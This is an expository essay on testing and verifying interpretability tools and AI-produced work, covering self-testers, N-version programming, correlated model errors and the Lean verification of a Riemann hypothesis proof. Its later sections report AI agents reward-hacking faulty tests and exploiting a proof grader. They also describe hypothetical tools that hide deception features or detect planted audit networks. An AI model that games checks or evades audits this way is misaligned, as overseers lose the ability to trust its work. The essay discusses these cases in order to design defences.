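Bits can be added so that 1 + 1 = 0, and strings of n bits can be added one position at a time, so that 110 + 011 = 101. A function f that turns such a string into a single bit is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all strings x and y. Every linear function adds up the bits at some fixed positions in the string. For example, the function that adds the first and third bits gives 1 for 110, 1 for 011 and 0 for 101, which fits the rule because 1 + 1 = 0.

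The test has three steps:

1. Choose x and y independently, with every string equally likely.
2. Run the program on x, y and x + y.
3. Accept if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012) states the theorem that if the test accepts f with probability at least 1 − ε, then f agrees with some linear function on at least a fraction 1 − ε of all strings. So 300 clean trials show, with 95% confidence, that the program matches a linear function on about 99% of inputs. This limits how often the program can depart from linear form, whereas no number of clean trials could give such a limit for the relations above.

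To prove this, for each linear function S, let c(S) be the fraction of strings on which f agrees with S minus the fraction on which it disagrees. By Fourier analysis, the squares of all the c(S) add up to 1, and the test accepts with probability ½ + ½ Σ c(S)³. The sum of cubes is at most the largest c(S) times the sum of squares, and since the squares sum to 1, it is at most the largest c(S). If f disagrees with the closest linear function on a fraction d of strings, the largest c(S) is 1 − 2d. The test therefore accepts with probability at most ½ + ½(1 − 2d) = 1 − d.

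The constant depends on the kind of function. In *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues proved that, for bits, a function at distance d from the nearest linear one fails at least a fraction d of trials. For functions between finite groups in general, they credit Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld with a weaker guarantee of 2d/9. After 300 clean trials, the weaker guarantee allows a distance of up to about 4.5% instead of 1%.

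Coppersmith's example shows why the general case is harder. Take the numbers 0 to 8, with addition that wraps around at 9, and let f round each number to the nearest multiple of 3. The rule f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) fails for 1 + 1, because 1 rounds to 0 and 2 rounds to 3. But f still passes 78% of trials, even though it disagrees with every linear function on at least two-thirds of the inputs.

The theorem also assumes that each input bit is 1 with probability 0.5. If the probability is 0.1 for x and y, a bit of x + y is 1 with probability 0.18, so the third input comes from a different distribution. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) studies tests for such cases that draw several related inputs together.

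### Close to some linear function, but which one?

A function that always returns 0 is linear, so it passes every trial. There are 2ⁿ linear functions of n bits, and a program that computes the wrong one also passes. For example, a program that returns the third bit when it should add the first two is wrong on half of all strings but never violates the relation.

For a program that should compute the remainder of x after division by R, the linearity test checks that the remainders of two numbers add up, modulo R, to the remainder of their sum. A program that doubles every remainder would pass, so Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld added another test, which Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. The second test checks that adding 1 to x adds 1 to the remainder, modulo R, and the doubling program fails it.

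Together the two tests form a self-tester. The one for modular multiplication passes programs that are wrong on at most 1 in 864 inputs and fails those that are wrong on at least 1 in 16, with no guarantee in between. For 95% confidence, it needs about 5,000 trials of the linearity test and 140 of the other test. *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof* (2014) includes a tester for programs that are only meant to compute some linear function, so it doesn't need to identify which one.

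A tester can also use a program that passes to correct its errors. To find the right value for a string x, the tester chooses a random y and computes f(y) + f(x + y). If f is wrong on at most 1% of strings, this gives the right value at least 98% of the time, even if f(x) is wrong, because y and x + y are each random strings. Repeating this with new choices of y and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely. To identify the linear function, the tester can compute the corrected value for each of the n strings that contain a single 1. The function adds up the positions where that value is 1.

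### Could an interpretability tool have such a test?

The linearity test works because linear functions are the only ones that always satisfy its relation, and any function that nearly always satisfies it is nearly linear. A relation with this property is called a robust characterization, and *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (1996) proves one for polynomials.

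Among interpretability outputs, SHAP scores seem a promising candidate. They use a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players. Shapley proved that it is the only rule with four properties:

- The scores add up to the total.
- Interchangeable players get equal scores.
- A player who never makes a difference gets zero.
- The scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each.

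The last property is itself a linearity condition. A tester can combine two models by adding their outputs, then check whether the tool's scores for the combined model equal the sum of its scores for the two originals. A tool that always returned zeros would pass, just as the zero function passes the linearity test, so the tester also needs cases with known answers. For example, if a model's output rises by 1 only when three features are all present, each of them should get a score of one third. With ten features there are 1,023 models of this type, one for each non-empty set of features, and their correct scores determine the scores for every other model.

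This has the same structure as a self-tester, but it doesn't yet have the same guarantee. The theorem for bits assumes every input is equally likely, and there is no obvious equivalent for trained networks, which are a very unusual sample of all possible functions. Someone would have to prove that a tool which nearly always passes on the sampled models is also nearly right on the networks people want to explain. Even then, the test would establish only that the tool computes SHAP scores, which may not be what a user needs to know.

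The accepted criteria for circuits and features don't single out one correct report, as the tiny XOR network showed. A characterization would therefore require an agreed definition of the output first.

When a tool's builder supplies an exact definition, testers may not need a metamorphic relation. If a component's score is defined as the change in the output after replacing its activation with its average, a tester can check 300 randomly chosen scores with about 300 extra runs of the model. If all 300 are right, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the scores in that report are wrong. The three useless tools would fail this check almost immediately.

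## Shared errors and tools whose builder is not trusted

When nobody can check a tool's reports directly, it is reassuring if a second tool gives the same ones, but less so if the two tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of cases. If they always fail together, both are wrong in 1% of cases and the second tool adds nothing. More tools don't necessarily help. If half of each tool's errors come from a cause they all share, a hundred tools will still be wrong together in 0.5% of cases.

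Comparing two tools misses an error only if both give the same wrong answer. If both pick the wrong attention head out of 144, they may well pick different ones, and the mismatch reveals the error. But when both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they necessarily give the same answer, so the comparison misses the error.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers proposed making critical software reliable by running several separately written versions and taking a majority vote, a method called N-version programming. Some also proposed testing without an oracle by treating an output as correct whenever two versions agreed. Both ideas depend on separate programmers making different mistakes.

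Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the screening wouldn't remove common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another version they had good reason to trust.

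The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. One version from California failed on 936 inputs, including all 323 on which one version from Virginia failed. If their failures were independent, the two would be expected to overlap on fewer than one input.

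About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had worked too casually and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own study of six versions, which had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that this study had counted faults instead of testing whether failures coincided, and that its 64-page specification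 had dictated much of the design. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 versions, with one of the critics on its team, that had also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently.

Another objection was that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failing versions produce similar outputs. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is fair for a missile defense system, but in testing, a mismatch is useful because it reveals a failure. With all 27 versions, a tester would have seen a mismatch whenever any version failed, because at least 19 versions were right on any given test. The risk of missing a failure is greater with only two versions, such as the pair that shared 323 failures.

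*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent when software has to be extremely reliable. This is plausible because showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure.

### AI models make similar mistakes

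Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed the screening, and 27 of those ran a million inputs without failing. At least two versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

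Writing versions in different programming languages didn't reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of faulty versions in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions used the circle that passes through all three points, which is far larger than the smallest circle that contains them when the points lie almost on a line.

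Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single versions to 131 when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three. However, one version accounted for 10,469 failures. Without it, the average for single versions would have been about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that version.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five versions of a program gave only about 44% of the reliability gain that would be possible if the versions failed independently, and less than 30% when all the versions came from the same model. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a tester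 would benefit most from an independent check.

Models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

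Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They also found that AI judges give higher marks to models whose answers resemble their own, even when the analysis corrects for accuracy.

Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. If a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error, and this would affect accurate models most. The models are also old, so the exact rates may no longer hold. Still, a tester should expect shared mistakes if one model writes both an interpretability tool and the tool meant to check it. A single shared part can be enough to cause them, as when two neural network verifiers gave the same false verdicts because of a fault in a library they both used.

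### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also copy one another while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code failed. The only way to pass was to write code that targeted the test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed. Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

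Rejecting the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. A likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test.

The results depend a lot on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the 94% doesn't show how often such an outbreak would start in practice. But it suggests that the agents that build a tool shouldn't share a working record with the agents that test it.

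### When the builder knows the tests

A builder who knows the tests can write a tool that passes them without doing its job. The three useless tools show how easy this is for some relations, but a dishonest builder could write one that is much harder to detect, such as a tool that correctly reports all of a network's features except those involved in deceiving users. This tool satisfies the relations because it always makes the same omission. It leaves out the same features after the tester rotates or renumbers the network. Its report changes as it should when the tester randomizes the weights, and if the tester doubles the effect of some unrelated feature, that feature's score doubles too. To catch the omission, a tester would need a case where the correct report includes a deception feature.

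A clean test record is also less reassuring when the builder may be dishonest. Even after 300 clean trials, violations could still occur on about 1% of similar inputs. If the remaining faults are accidental, there is no particular reason for them to affect the networks that matter most, but a dishonest builder would target those networks.

A reward for passing may be enough to make a builder cheat a checker, even without an elaborate plan. According to tbreak, a September 2026 preprint describes a group of AI agents that had to prove theorems for an automatic grader. After 37 genuine solutions, one agent's exploit helped the group clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, for instance by auditing fake proofs and warning others, but they had no way to enforce their objections.

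### Keeping the tests from the builder

One remedy is to choose the tests only after the builder can no longer change the tool:

1. The builder hands over a frozen copy of the tool, including any language model it uses.
2. The tester draws networks and transformations at random.
3. The tester runs the tool without internet access and clears its memory between runs.

A tool that only stored the correct reports for well-known test networks would fail. But the builder may know what kinds of transformation to expect. For example, a tool that rewrites every network in a standard form can handle any renumbering, even if the builder didn't know which one the tester would draw.

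Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If each useless tool independently has a 5% chance of passing and the builder may submit 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The tester should limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter, and should publish the failures along with the pass.

Planted answers are better for detecting deliberate omissions. A tester could train a network to deceive users in a specific way, mix it with ordinary networks, and see whether the tool reports the deception. The builder must not learn which networks contain planted behaviors or what the behaviors are. Even then, the test covers only behaviors that the tester thought of. A dishonest builder might also design the tool to recognize planted networks by the traces that narrow training can leave, and to report deception only in those.

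It also helps if the testers share no code, AI model or working record with the builder, though this removes only some of the known causes of shared errors. Students on opposite sides of the United States made the same mistakes, and so do models from different companies. Testers who learned the field from the same papers as the builder may have the same mistaken idea of what a feature is.

### Checking one answer at a time

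Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed program checkers, which let people use a program without trusting it. A checker receives an input and the program's answer, and may also run the program on other inputs. With high probability, it must accept if the program is always correct and reject if the answer it was given is wrong, whatever the program does on other inputs.

A standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The program decides whether two graphs, G and H, are the same apart from how their points are numbered. Suppose it returns "different". The checker then does the following:

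1. Flip a coin to choose G or H.
2. Renumber the points of the chosen graph at random.
3. Ask the program whether the result is the same as G apart from the numbering.
4. Reject the original answer if the program is wrong about which graph the coin chose.

If G and H are different, a correct program always passes. If they are the same, the renumbered graph contains no information about the coin, so the program has a 50% chance of passing each round and about a one in a million chance of passing 20. Knowing the procedure in advance doesn't help the builder, because the program has no way to determine which response will pass. If the program returns "same", the checker can use further questions to find a matching numbering, then compare the lines directly.

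A similar test could work for a tool meant to distinguish mechanisms. The tester could take the two networks that compute a maximum by different steps, choose one at random, disguise it by rescaling and renumbering its neurons, and use the tool to identify it. A tool that relies only on the input-output function would do no better than chance. Passing 20 rounds would be strong evidence that the tool detects some difference between the networks, though it might still describe that difference incorrectly.

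### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, mathematicians had to decide whether to believe an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found it using the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read in full, but it was written in Lean, so a computer could check every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the day after its release.

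Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to check proofs. Users don't have to trust the kernel either, because they can export a proof and run it through other checkers, including ones they write themselves (de Moura, 2025). A bug in one checker is unlikely to be in all the others, though this again assumes that the checkers' errors are independent.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that this argument came into question in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof, although Breitner hadn't seen an agent try this without being asked to. Breitner first built a checker that justified each of its steps in a simpler logic, so users could trust every proof it accepted without trusting the whole checker. The idea is similar to that of a program checker, but Breitner's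 checker was too slow. Breitner later created con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four conditions for accepting the result:

- **The statement is right.** The hypothesis was already defined in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted the definition.
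- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** The community wrote a separate file containing the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched what Alpöge had proved.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted the exported file. This file couldn't run any code, so nothing hidden in the source could interfere.

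*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that Andrew Sutherland of MIT used Claude Code to run many of the checks. Builder and tester thus relied on AI from the same company. This would normally be a concern, but it mattered little here because the verdicts came from the checking programs, and anyone with a large enough computer could download the files and repeat the fastest check in under four minutes. Two older checkers gave no verdict because they didn't support one construction in the proof, and Sutherland counted this as neither acceptance nor rejection.

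The number of checkers that agreed is only part of why the result is convincing. They all check the same logic, so in principle they could share a mistake about it. The correctness proofs for con-leche and another checker, con-ron, address this possibility, assuming standard set theory is sound. No checker could have detected an error in the definition of the hypothesis, so it was important that people other than the builder had written and examined it.

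Interpretability lacks both the formal statement and the small checker that made this possible. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines of Lean using the library's existing definitions, but there is no comparable statement of what it means for a direction to represent refusal. The builder of a tool often supplies both the definition and the evidence. Narrower claims can be exact enough for a short script to check, such as a claim that replacing 12 particular activations changes a model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". But a user may want to know that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive, and nobody knows how to write that as a theorem that a small program could check.

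### Validating interpretability research done by AI

AI already does parts of interpretability research, and some ways of checking its work depend more than others on another AI's judgment. Tests of feature labels depend on it fairly little. The same model may write a label and use it to predict which texts activate the feature, but researchers compare those predictions with the network's actual activations. If a model only judged whether a label sounded right, a misconception it shared with the model that wrote the label could go unnoticed.

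An AI agent that knows how researchers will score its work may find ways to raise the score without improving the explanation. For example, some trained autoencoders score better than an ideal one on one measure, so an agent told to maximize that measure would have reason to prefer an incorrect autoencoder to the correct one.

For whole investigations, AuditBench compares an agent's guesses with behaviors that researchers installed in the model. This is a much better check, but only if the agent doesn't know the list of 14 behaviors. An agent that had seen the list could submit ten of them as its ten guesses and succeed about 71% of the time without examining the model.

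When there is no planted answer, researchers can ask the agent to list specific edits to the network and predict the effect of each before anyone tests them. Someone else would then write a script to make those edits on new inputs, along with some edits the agent hadn't chosen. This would show whether the agent can predict what the network does, but a person would still have to judge whether its explanation goes beyond those predictions.
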